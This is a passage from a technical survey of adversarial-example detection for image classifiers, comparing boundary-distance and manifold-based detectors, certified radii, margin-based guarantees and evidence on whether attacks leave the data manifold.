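In the worked example in the plane, the boundary detector with a threshold of 0.1 missed the longer attack, which moved the input by 0.392 and so exceeded the budget of 0.1. With a threshold of 0.4, the detector catches all three attacks, including the on-manifold error that the manifold detector missed. But it also rejects every clean input between $x_1 = -1.74$ and $x_1 = 2.34$, including both clean points in the example. If the classifier had ignored $x_2$, the same threshold would have rejected only the clean inputs between $x_1 = -0.1$ and $x_1 = 0.7$.

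An exact detector's false rejections are closely tied to the classifier's weakness. An attacker can change the label of any correctly classified input within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary while staying within the budget. The detector rejects all of these inputs, even if nobody attacks them.

Rejections can cause problems too. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and then needs a human to step in. An attacker can also cause rejections on purpose. If a clean input is $1.2\varepsilon$ from the boundary, a perturbation of $0.2\varepsilon$ can push it into the rejected zone. An earlier method that Chen and colleagues tested rejected only 1.82% of clean MNIST digits, but for 99.3% of the digits it rejected at least one version perturbed by no more than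 0.02.

They also work out what happens with a lower threshold, $\delta\varepsilon$, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. Count an input as an error if an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can get a wrong label accepted, or if the detector rejects it after a perturbation of at most $\alpha\varepsilon$. For two classes, the error rate is then no higher than that of the classifier without a detector, facing an attacker with the budget

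$$\varepsilon' = \max\{(\alpha+\delta)\varepsilon,\; (1-\delta)\varepsilon\}.$$

If only rejections of clean inputs count ($\alpha = 0$), the full threshold $\delta = 1$ gives $\varepsilon' = \varepsilon$, which is no improvement. Halving the threshold to $\delta = 1/2$ gives $\varepsilon' = \varepsilon/2$, the lowest possible value.

A short argument shows why half is special. The straight line from $x$ to $x'$ has to cross the boundary somewhere, and neither point can be farther from the boundary than from that crossing. Therefore

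$$b(x) + b(x') \leq \|x - x'\| \leq \varepsilon,$$

and at least one of the two distances is $\varepsilon/2$ or less. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, prove the corresponding result for their networks: with half the threshold, no two accepted inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other have different labels. The link between detecting attacks at one radius and classifying correctly at half of it is the subject of *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021).

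The half threshold does not catch every attack. The clean point (0.4, 0) is 0.020 from the boundary. If an attacker moves it 0.4 straight across, it ends up 0.38 beyond the boundary, where a detector with a threshold of 0.2 accepts it. This attack can do harm even though the detector would have rejected the clean point. For example, if a content filter sends rejected images to a human reviewer, the attack lets a banned image skip that review.

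Leino and colleagues would like the rejected zone to contain only points off the data manifold, which would give a detector the guarantee without false alarms. This is impossible in the plane example, where clean data run continuously from one class into the other.

### Certified radii

The guarantee fails if the detector overestimates a boundary distance. The attack-based estimates of the previous section are upper bounds, so they can be too large. A detector with a guarantee needs a lower bound, called a certified radius, and must flag every input for which it cannot certify a radius of $\varepsilon$. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that a classifier can be hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it. On such a classifier, a certified detector would flag many inputs that are far from the boundary.

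The 2017 paper on provable defenses replaces each ReLU unit with a simpler, convex set of possible outputs that includes all the real ones. This gives a lower bound on the predicted class's lead over each other class, for all perturbations within the budget. If every bound is positive, no attack within the budget can have produced the input.

On MNIST, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, the paper's network trained to make the bounds tight misclassified 1.80% of clean images, and 5.82% lacked a certificate for the true class. The detector would therefore flag between 4.0% and 5.8% of clean images. With an ordinary network, no image had a certificate for its true class, so the detector would flag at least 98.9%. Most of these alarms would remain even if the bound were exact, since PGD raised the ordinary network's error rate to 81.7%.

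Randomized smoothing, which works with any classifier, adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote of the predicted labels. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label would get at least a share $p$ of the votes, the result cannot change within an $\ell_2$ distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a share of 61% gives a radius of 0.14. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* by Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), smoothing certified 70.1% of ImageNet images at this radius, using 2,000 passes through the network per image. A detector that required the certificate would reject the other 30%.

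Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the certification to one pass by giving a weaker guarantee. On average, at most 5% of future inputs are accepted with a changed label. The 5% is a share of all inputs, so it doesn't imply a TPR of 95%. If an attacker could change the labels of 20% of inputs, accepting 5% would mean missing a quarter of the successful attacks. The one-pass version certified 56.1% of images.

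A smoothing certificate also applies only to the majority vote. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used smoothed radii to protect an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 0.1, the rule flagged 53.0% of attacks and 60.2% of clean images. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the attacks had fooled the ordinary network and the majority vote may still have been correct, with a large radius.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that a certificate cannot distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones, because adversarial examples can have certificates too. The objection is right if the attacker can exceed the budget. The longer attack in the plane ends 0.196 from the boundary, so its wrong label would get a valid certificate for a radius of 0.1. Cullen and colleagues conclude that only the absence of a certificate is reliable, actionable information. That conclusion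 is too strong when the defender knows the attacker's budget, but defenders rarely know it.

### A bound on the adversarial margin

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (October 2026) derive a guarantee from the classifier's margin. Write $q(x)$ for the margin and $L$ for the Lipschitz constant of the classifier's list of scores. Their lemma states that a successful adversarial example satisfies

$$q(x') \leq cL\|x'-x\| - q(x),$$

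with $c = \sqrt{2}$ for the $\ell_2$ norm. The more confident the classifier was about the clean input, the less confident it can be about the adversarial one.

The proof is short. Let $y$ be the label of $x$ and $j$ the label of $x'$. The margin is the lead over the strongest rival, so it can't exceed the lead over any particular class:

$$q(x) \leq f_y(x) - f_j(x), \qquad q(x') \leq f_j(x') - f_y(x').$$

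Adding the two inequalities gives

$$q(x) + q(x') \leq [f_j(x') - f_j(x)] + [f_y(x) - f_y(x')].$$

The right-hand side is the sum of two score changes, so it is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the $\ell_2$ length of the whole change in scores. That length is at most $L\|x'-x\|$. In the plane example, $cL$ is $\sqrt{26}$, so the longer attack can have a margin of at most $5.10 \times 0.392 - 1 = 1$, and its margin is exactly 1.

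The defender doesn't know the clean input $x$ or its margin $q(x)$. But $q(x)$ is never negative, so the defender can replace it with zero and flag $z$ whenever $q(z) \le cL\varepsilon$. This test catches every attack within the budget.

### An unexplained advantage on SortNet

This test needs a valid $L$, and for ordinary networks the known bounds are far too large to be useful. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues therefore tried it on SortNet, an architecture with a Lipschitz constant of 1 by design. They compared it with flagging every input whose certified radius is below $\varepsilon$. Both rules caught all the attacks on CIFAR-10, but their false positive rates differed:

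| $\ell_2$ budget | Certified radius below $\varepsilon$ | Rule from the lemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.0% | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 59.0% | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 86.0% | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 100.0% | 95.0% |

There should be no difference, because the certified radius, $q(z)/(cL)$, is below $\varepsilon$ exactly when $q(z) < cL\varepsilon$. The appendices contain the proofs and further results but don't explain the gap.

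One possible cause is the norm. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced SortNet, which is 1-Lipschitz in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and has a safe radius of half the margin. A perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm is at least as large as its $\ell_\infty$ norm, so half the margin is also a safe $\ell_2$ radius. With $c = \sqrt{2}$ and $L = 1$, the lemma would give a larger radius, 0.71 times the margin, so fewer inputs would be flagged. But this radius is valid only if the network is also 1-Lipschitz in $\ell_2$, which does not follow from its being 1-Lipschitz in $\ell_\infty$.

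For example, let the two scores be $u$ and $-u$, where $u$ is a pixel value minus 0.5. This classifier is 1-Lipschitz in $\ell_\infty$. An attack of size 0.5 can move $u$ from 0.01 to −0.49, where the margin is 0.98. The rule with $\sqrt{2}$ flags only margins up to 0.71, so it misses the attack.

An appendix adds to this suspicion by separating out adversarial examples whose measured slope between two points exceeds the global constant, which is impossible if the constant is valid. But the change of norm doesn't fully explain the table either. The lemma's rule at a budget of 0.5 would flag all margins below 0.71, and the other rule at 0.3 would flag all margins below 0.60. The lemma's rule should therefore reject at least as many clean images, but the table shows 58.5% for the lemma's rule and 59.0% for the other. The evaluation may also have used a positive value for the clean margin instead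 of zero. Until someone explains the gap, the lower rates are not good evidence for a better certified rule.

The paper's discussion also reports an FPR of 35% to 41% for the "fully certified detector" at a budget of 0.5, but the table gives 58.5%. The lower figures belong to two approximate detectors, which do not guarantee detection.

### Two detectors for ordinary networks

The approximate detectors replace the unknown clean input with a point $z'$, found by a ten-step attack on $z$, and replace $L$ with a slope $L'$ measured near the input. As the previous section showed, the basic detector flags $z$ exactly when the attack has changed the label, meaning $q(z') \leq 0$ for the label of $z$. The clean original of an adversarial example within the budget always has a different label, so the detector misses the example only when the attack fails to find a point with a different label.

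The refined detector also uses a nearby, more confident point $\tilde z$, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call the local centroid and find with ten steps of gradient ascent on the margin. An adversarial example and its centroid share a label, so the lemma applies to the centroid and the clean input. The triangle inequality then gives

$$\|\tilde z - z\| \geq \frac{q(\tilde z) + q(x)}{cL} - \varepsilon$$

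for every adversarial example $z$ within the budget. The detector substitutes $q(z')$ for $q(x)$ and $L'$ for $L$, and flags inputs that satisfy the result.

This rule simplifies too. Let $D$ be the distance from $\tilde z$ to $z'$, or $\varepsilon$ if that is larger. Putting in the formula for $L'$ turns the test into

$$\|\tilde z - z\| + \varepsilon \geq D\,\frac{q(\tilde z) + q(z')}{q(\tilde z) - q(z')}.$$

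If the attack changed the label, $q(z')$ is zero or negative and the fraction is at most 1. Because $z'$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $z$, $D$ is never larger than the left-hand side. Given the same $z'$, the refined detector therefore flags everything the basic one flags, and also flags some inputs whose labels nearly changed.

This explains why the two have such similar results. The table shows the TPR, FPR and certified share (explained below) in percent, for attacks that take repeated gradient steps within the budget:

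| Network | Budget | Basic detector | Refined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.1 | 100 / 29.5 / 76.4 | 100 / 29.9 / 75.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.5 | 100 / 92.7 / 82.6 | 100 / 93.6 / 78.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 99.5 / 9.0 / 20.4 | 99.7 / 9.4 / 63.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 99.8 / 54.8 / 41.9 | 99.8 / 53.5 / 76.3 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 0.1 | 97.4 / 2.8 / 35.1 | 100 / 3.6 / 63.0 |
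| CIFAR-10, SortNet | 0.1 | 99.0 / 9.3 / 58.1 | 100 / 10.1 / 36.5 |
| CIFAR-10, SortNet | 0.5 | 99.5 / 35.3 / 65.3 | 100 / 40.7 / 50.0 |

On ResNet-50 at a budget of 1.0, the refined detector has the lower FPR. This is algebraically impossible if both detectors use the same images and the same $z'$, so the runs probably used different images or different values of $z'$.

The budgets are small. An $\ell_2$ change of 0.1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by less than half a step on the 0 to 255 scale. Even so, the detectors reject almost 30% of clean images. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the refined detector catches all attacks at a budget of 2/255 but flags 90.5% of clean images. Researchers commonly test CIFAR-10 classifiers at a larger budget of 8/255.

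The most effective remedy is to change the classifier. Adversarial training cut the refined detector's FPR by about two thirds at a budget of 0.5. At a budget of 0.1, it also cut the basic detector's FPR from 29.5% to 7.0%, but lowered its TPR from 100% to 94.9%. Training on noisy images helped less, and the refined detector still rejected 51.5% of clean images at a budget of 0.5.

### The certified share

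The certified share is the percentage of successful adversarial examples within the budget that the detector rejects and for which the measured slope $L'$ is large enough to satisfy the theory. For the basic detector, "large enough" means at least

$$L^* = \frac{q(x') + q(x)}{c\,\|x'-x\|}.$$

This formula requires the clean input $x$, so researchers who made the adversarial example can compute it, but a defender who receives an unknown image can't. The certified share can therefore be measured only in experiments, and the defender can't check a certificate for any individual decision.

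The condition also depends more on the detector than the word "certified" suggests. The proof in the appendix shows that $L' \geq L^*$ implies $q(z') \leq -q(x)$, so the search must have found a point where the adversarial example's wrong label trails by at least as much as the right label led on the clean image. An example therefore counts as certified when the search succeeded by a wide enough margin, and nothing guarantees in advance that the search will do so on the next attack.

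Work on patch attacks, in which the attacker replaces a small area of the image, uses a stronger notion of guaranteed detection. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes a defence with separate certification and warning functions. Before deployment, the certification function checks a clean image. If the image passes, the warning function will flag every harmful patched version of it. The defender can't certify unknown inputs after deployment, but each certificate covers all allowed attacks on an image, not just the one a researcher tried.

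Zhang, Zhu and colleagues can raise their certified share by taking the largest slope from several searches. For the basic detector at a budget of 0.1, this raised the share from 76.4% to 93.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.2% to 86.5% on ImageNet. The FPR rose by 2.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on ImageNet. A larger slope makes the detector flag more inputs, including some whose labels the search did not change, so this version no longer reduces to the simple test.

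### An attacker who maximises the margin

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tested an attack designed with the lemma in mind. It uses 100 optimisation steps to search within the budget for the wrong answer with the largest margin. On CIFAR-10, both detectors caught all the resulting examples at every budget from 0.05 to 0.5. On ImageNet at 0.1, the basic detector's TPR dropped to 87.4%, while the refined detector's was 99.0%. Of all attempts, including those that failed to fool the classifier, at most 2.8% got past the basic detector and 0.9% past the refined one.

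The certified share fell much more. On CIFAR-10 at 0.1, it dropped from 76.4% to 9.0% for the basic detector and from 75.0% to 8.5% for the refined one. Using several searches raised it to 98.0% and 77.5%, respectively.

A large margin is the right target for an attacker facing a detector that compares the margin with a known $cL\varepsilon$. These two detectors depend on a ten-step search, so an attacker could evade them more directly by looking for a point from which the gradients lead the search away from the boundary. The clean original would still be within the budget, but the detector would not find it. The published test did not optimise for this, so its low evasion rates are weak evidence about how well such an attack would work.

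### Comparison with detectors that have no certificate

ContraNet trains a generator that takes the predicted class into account, and flags images that the generator reconstructs badly. On CIFAR-10 it rejected 9.0% of clean images. At a budget of 0.05 it caught 87.0% of attacks, while the basic detector caught all of them but rejected 15.3% of clean images. Which detector is better at that budget depends on how serious a false alarm is. The choice is easier at 0.5, where ContraNet caught 85.0% of attacks and the basic detector caught all of them but rejected 92.7% of clean images.

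Attack as Defense is more similar to the refined detector. On ImageNet with a vision transformer and a budget of 0.3, the refined detector had a higher TPR (99.0% against 90.3%) and a lower FPR (8.2% against 11.2%). At a budget of 0.5, its TPR was still 99.0%, but its FPR had risen to 15.4%. Attack as Defense keeps its threshold fixed and misses more adversarial examples, whereas a detector that adjusts its threshold to the declared budget has to reject more clean images as the budget grows.

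## Whether adversarial examples leave the data manifold

The guarantees for boundary detectors do not depend on where clean data lie, but manifold detectors rely on Feinman and colleagues' assumption that adversarial examples leave the data manifold. Later tests of that assumption have had mixed results.

### A dataset with a known manifold

Nobody knows the exact manifold of photographs or handwriting, so Stutz and colleagues built FONTS, a dataset whose manifold is known. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and applied random shifts, shears, scalings and rotations to produce images of 28 by 28 pixels. Two numbers set the shift, two the shear, one the scale and one the rotation, so the images of each letter in each typeface form a six-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space of pixel values.

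They attacked convolutional classifiers with PGD, using an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 and stopping as soon as the label changed. For each of 4,377 adversarial examples, they then searched for the transformation that produced the closest image on the manifold. The closest image was almost always the original one, so the manifold distance was about equal to the size of the perturbation:

$$\|x' - \pi(x')\|_2 \approx \|x' - x\|_2.$$

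The attacks moved images off the manifold in a direction almost perpendicular to it. The search for the nearest image on the manifold kept the original letter and typeface, so it could have missed a closer image in another typeface. The result is still the clearest evidence that ordinary attacks leave the manifold.

It is weaker evidence that attacks move off the manifold more than random noise does. A random direction in 784 dimensions is typically only about 5° from perpendicular to a six-dimensional surface, so random noise would leave FONTS at nearly the same angle. A manifold detector has to distinguish attacks from harmless noise as well as from noise-free images.

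Stutz and colleagues found the same pattern with their nearest-neighbour approximation on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. But they point out that this measurement used the clean original as well as the altered image, so it can't serve as a detector.

They also give a theoretical argument. Suppose training has made the expected loss $g$ constant, and close to zero, everywhere on the manifold near $x$. Moving along the manifold then doesn't change the loss, so every tangent direction $t$ satisfies

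$$t^\top \nabla g(x) = 0.$$

The gradient, unless it is zero, is perpendicular to the manifold, and an attack that follows it moves straight off.

This argument depends on the loss being constant along the manifold. In the worked example in the plane, the classifier's score also changed along the horizontal axis, and the score's gradient pointed in the direction (1, 5), about 11° from vertical. Near a point where the decision boundary crosses the manifold, the loss has to rise along the manifold, so the argument fails where on-manifold errors occur.

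### Codimension

A manifold's codimension is the number of independent directions that lead off it. For a $k$-dimensional manifold in a $d$-dimensional space, this is $d-k$, so each surface in FONTS has a codimension of 778. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) argues that high codimension is a main reason adversarial examples are so common.

To resist every attack of size $\varepsilon$, a classifier has to be right throughout a tube of radius $\varepsilon$ around the manifold. The tube has all $d$ dimensions of the input space, even if the manifold has only two. Suppose the manifold is a flat square, with training points in a grid just close enough together that balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around them cover it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's bound implies that these balls fill at most a share $\pi/d$ of the tube, which is 3.1% in 100 dimensions and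 0.3% in 1,000. As $d$ grows, the training points constrain a smaller share of the space around the square, even though the square itself is no harder to classify.

In one experiment, the two classes were concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, placed in spaces of increasing dimension. The training set contained 1,000 points sampled from each circle. As the codimension rose, the networks became steadily easier to fool with both one-step and iterative attacks. A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled almost all of the same adversarial examples correctly, so the attacked points were generally still closest to their own circle.

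Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured how close the one-step perturbations came to being perpendicular to the circles. The last column of this table adds the share one would expect from random directions:

| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At low codimension, the networks clearly cause attacks to leave the manifold. At a codimension of 500, attacks still leave the manifold, but they are less perpendicular to it than random noise is, so the number of directions off the manifold is enough to explain why they leave.

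### Tilted boundaries

Codimension explains why a classifier can make errors just off the manifold, but not why the decision boundary comes so close to the data. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) proposes that the boundary tilts towards the data along directions in which the data hardly vary.

In "A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples", Tanay and Griffin argue that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is not enough to cause adversarial examples. Their counterexample uses 100 by 100 pixel images whose left half is random noise and whose right half is black for one class and white for the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half, so moving an image towards the boundary turns its right half grey. A person would also call that image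 halfway between the classes. The classifier therefore has no adversarial examples, even though it is linear and its inputs have 10,000 dimensions.

Tilting the decision boundary can bring it much closer to the data points with almost no loss of accuracy on clean data. Suppose the data have variance 1 in the direction that separates the classes and variance 0.000001 in another direction. Tanay and Griffin calculate that tilting the boundary's perpendicular from 9° to 81° towards the second direction changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data. If we ignore the tiny variance, the same tilt cuts the distance from each point to the boundary by 84%. The boundary in the worked example was tilted in this way.

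They attribute strong tilts to overfitting, and they find that stronger regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions, reduces the tilts in linear classifiers. Their mathematical analysis covers only linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to neural networks by conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt. In its experiments, training with stronger attacks left adversarial examples closer to their projections onto the manifold. Adversarial training reduces a boundary detector's false alarms, but this result suggests that it also makes adversarial examples harder for a manifold detector to catch.

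### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose that a neural network's decision boundary forms in two stages. Early in training, the boundary moves close to the whole data manifold, which they call clinging. Later it develops shallow dimples that put each training example on the correct side. Shallow dimples are easier to learn if the classifier's scores change steeply in the direction perpendicular to the manifold, but this steepness also means that a tiny step off the manifold changes the label.

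Both phases were directly visible when the data lay on a line in the plane or on a flat sheet in three dimensions. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs of training and then fluctuated. This fits the two-phase account, although the distance was already small before training began.

For real images they approximated the manifold with autoencoders and ran PGD in three versions: unrestricted, confined to directions along the approximate manifold, and confined to directions off it. The table gives the average $\ell_2$ distance to the adversarial example, and the average distance between a clean image and its reconstruction:

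| Dataset | Unrestricted | Off-manifold | On-manifold | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.300 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 7.88 |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 38.76 |

On-manifold attacks needed changes about four to six times as large as off-manifold attacks did. On-manifold changes to a CIFAR-10 aeroplane coloured it like a bird and shortened its wings, while off-manifold changes looked like faint noise around the object.

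Under the model, perturbations should be roughly perpendicular to the manifold. In the paper's own measurements they were, but they were more perpendicular than random vectors only on CIFAR-10. The average ratio between a perturbation's length and the length of its on-manifold part was 3.68 on MNIST (about 7 is expected for random vectors), 5.59 on CIFAR-10 (about 4.9) and 5.5 on ImageNet (about 6.5). Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an exception because a linear classifier can handle it, but this doesn't explain the ImageNet result.

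The other objection is that the reconstruction errors are 2, 26 and 260 times the size of the unrestricted attacks. The researchers calculated the manifold's directions at the reconstructed image but applied them at the original, which is far away compared with the size of the attacks. The paper also lists mean squared errors. If these are averages per pixel value, they imply much smaller distances of about 0.15, 0.55 and 3.9, but the error still exceeds the attack on two of the three datasets.

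Ilyas and colleagues (2019) offer a rival explanation. They trained a network only on adversarial images with the wrong labels attached, and it still classified clean test images well. They concluded that adversarial perturbations contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the class but that people don't notice. Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of the result, in which the altered images form a shifted manifold and a boundary that separates them by their wrong labels runs close to the original boundary. They consider the two explanations compatible and associate non-robust features with off-manifold directions.

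That association can't be exact. A feature that predicts the class of clean images has to vary among them, so it can't lie entirely off their manifold. An autoencoder may discard the feature because it varies so little. If so, some attacks that look off-manifold are moving along directions that a better model of the manifold would include. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) still describes the cause of adversarial examples as an open problem, and Shamir and colleagues leave open why a perturbation made for one classifier often fools another.

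### Errors on the manifold itself

The best-known counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples leave the data manifold is a dataset of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained a network on 50 million random points to distinguish the spheres. The network made no errors on 20 million new points, but there were still adversarial examples on the spheres themselves.

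"Adversarial Spheres" modified PGD by rescaling the point to its original length after every step, which kept it on its own sphere. Its distance to the manifold was therefore always zero and its true class never changed, but the attack still found errors. From a random starting point on the inner sphere, the nearest error it found was 0.18 away on average. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

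Errors can be this rare and still this close because of the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. Gilmer and colleagues prove that if a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of an $n$-dimensional sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

"Adversarial Spheres" studies a classifier trained to separate two concentric spheres. If the classifier misclassifies 1% of the inner sphere, which has radius 1 in 500 dimensions, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about 0.10, however the errors are arranged. The paper concludes that, for this dataset, there is "no hope of finding some identifying characteristic of an adversarial example" that would show tampering.

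Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that Gilmer and colleagues' spheres are under-sampled. Even 50 million points are sparse on a 499-dimensional surface, whereas 1,000 points cover a circle densely. The spheres also have a codimension of only 1, which leaves an attacker little room off the manifold, while the circles lie in a large empty space. These differences make it unsurprising that errors turned up on the manifold for the spheres and off it for the circles.

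The geometry of the MNIST manifold alone doesn't force errors to be as close to images as they are. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that contained 1% of the data and was on average 6.59 away from an image, while a real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. They also constructed a set along a low-variance direction that contained 0.01% of the data but was on average 0.084 away, which is what a tilted boundary would produce.

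### Constructing on-manifold adversarial examples

Stutz and colleagues also produced on-manifold examples for images. They took the latent vector $z$ of a test image and looked for a small change $\zeta$ that would make the decoded image fool the classifier:

$$\max_{\zeta} \; \mathcal{L}(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \leq 0.3.$$

For FONTS, they could use the true generating process. For the other datasets, they trained a separate generator for each class, so that an altered 8, for instance, would remain an 8. The changes were recognisable, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. These examples were significantly harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

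When Stutz and colleagues increased the training set from 250 to 40,000 images, the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell along with the ordinary test error, while the success rate of unrestricted attacks hardly changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors found by deliberate search. More data will reduce these errors, but Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, argue that they can't disappear entirely where the classes overlap.

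A perfect manifold model would assign all of these examples a distance of zero, the same as clean images. It would therefore miss them, just as the manifold detector missed the on-manifold error in the worked example.

### Fitting error and stronger generators

With an imperfect model, clean images have positive distances too. If $\hat{M}$ is the fitted manifold and $\delta$ the perturbation, the triangle inequality gives

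$$|d_{\hat{M}}(x+\delta) - d_{\hat{M}}(x)| \leq \|\delta\|.$$

An attack can't raise the measured distance by more than its own size, and it usually raises it by much less. If a clean image is a distance $e$ from the fitted manifold and the attack adds a displacement $n$ at right angles to that error, the new distance is $\sqrt{e^2+n^2}$. With Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures, the distance rises from 7.88 to 7.886. With the smaller error of 0.55, it rises to 0.63. The detector doesn't have the original image, so it can't subtract $e$, and it has to recognise the increase even though distances also vary among clean images.

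Modern diffusion models may not give accurate measurements of small displacements, even if they generate realistic images. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) tested DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to remove it. On CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the attacked images were at a distance of 1.0 to 1.2 from the clean ones before this treatment and 3.6 to 3.7 afterwards. The model's own changes were about three times as large as the attack. Images with random noise of the same budget also ended at 3.6, almost the same distance as the attacked images. DiffPure adds a lot of noise on purpose, so a detector that used less might do better.

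Attackers can use the same generators. *NatADiff* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards images that a classifier gets wrong. In plots of image features for 12 pairs of classes, these images formed clusters between the true class and the target class. A detector might be able to exploit their position, although such plots can distort distances.

Recent papers also use "manifold" in other senses. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measures distances to a "perceptual manifold", the set of inputs that a classifier recognises as a given class. Across a range of models, natural images of things other than trucks were only slightly closer to the "truck" manifold than random noise was. A perceptual manifold includes inputs that the classifier wrongly recognises as the class, so distance from it is a poor measure of distance from clean data.

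Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, treat the manifold as the features relevant to the task. They study printed patches that hide cars from aerial cameras, and say these resemble on-manifold attacks because they sit on the object. A conspicuous patch could still be far off the manifold if distance is measured to the nearest clean image. The paper also notes that generative models of the manifold need roughly 10,000 training images, even when starting from a pretrained model, while a camera site may supply only hundreds.

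### Which attacks a manifold detector can see

A manifold detector can detect an attack only if the attack moves the input far enough off the manifold to be distinguished from the normal variation in clean inputs' distances. Ordinary gradient attacks on normally trained classifiers move inputs off the manifold, and they move them farther when the attacker aims for high confidence. Minimum-norm attacks also move inputs off the manifold, but the displacement may be smaller than the error in the fitted manifold. Attacks through a generator's latent space need not move inputs off the manifold at all.

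Many attacks could fall between these cases. Suppose the classifier's scores are roughly linear near an image, and that an attack moves a distance $a$ along the manifold and $n$ off it. With the average CIFAR-10 distances from Shamir and colleagues, it reaches the boundary when

$$\frac{a}{1.87} + \frac{n}{0.305} = 1.$$

The shortest combination has a length of 0.301, almost exactly the 0.300 measured for unrestricted attacks. The same calculation gives 1.01 for MNIST and 0.150 for ImageNet, which also match the measured lengths, so the linear approximation seems reasonable here.

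It implies that an attacker can move less off the manifold by moving more along it. On CIFAR-10, a total change of 1.0 could reduce the off-manifold part from about 0.3 to 0.14, and a change of 1.87 could eliminate it. Spread evenly over the image, 1.87 is 8.6 steps per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale, slightly more than the usual test budget of 8. Limiting the attacker to small perturbations makes on-manifold attacks harder but doesn't rule them out at common budgets.

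## Whether adversarial examples lie closer to the boundary than clean inputs

Manifold detectors fail on attacks that stay on the data manifold. Boundary detectors similarly fail on adversarial examples that are not unusually close to the decision boundary, unless the defender declares a perturbation budget and accepts the resulting false alarms. Some researchers have found adversarial examples hundreds of times closer to the boundary than clean inputs, while others have found them slightly farther away.

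### CLEVER scores before and after an attack

Zhao and colleagues computed CLEVER scores, which estimate a lower bound on boundary distance, for the first 100 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and for adversarial versions of them. The one-step attack used its full $\ell_\infty$ budget, 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. The iterative attack had the same budgets but stopped at the first misclassification. The few-pixel attack JSMA also stops when it succeeds, and Carlini and Wagner's attack ran with $\kappa = 0$. The average scores were:

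| Input | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.557 | 0.385 |
| One-step | 0.109 | 0.274 |
| Iterative, stopped at first error | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| JSMA | 0.055 | 0.013 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |

On MNIST, every attack left images at least 32 times closer to the boundary than clean ones. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack left them 770 times closer, but the one-step attack left them only 1.4 times closer. The 90% confidence intervals for clean images (0.20 to 0.57) and one-step images (0.11 to 0.44) overlap so much that 100 images are too few to establish a difference. The other three attacks are designed to stop at or near the boundary, so their results largely reflect their stopping rules.

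CLEVER can also measure the distance to one particular class. For Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues found that the ratio was 828 towards the second most likely class, which is often the image's original class, and 4.7 towards the least likely class. These adversarial examples are therefore extremely close to the region they came from, but not to every other class.

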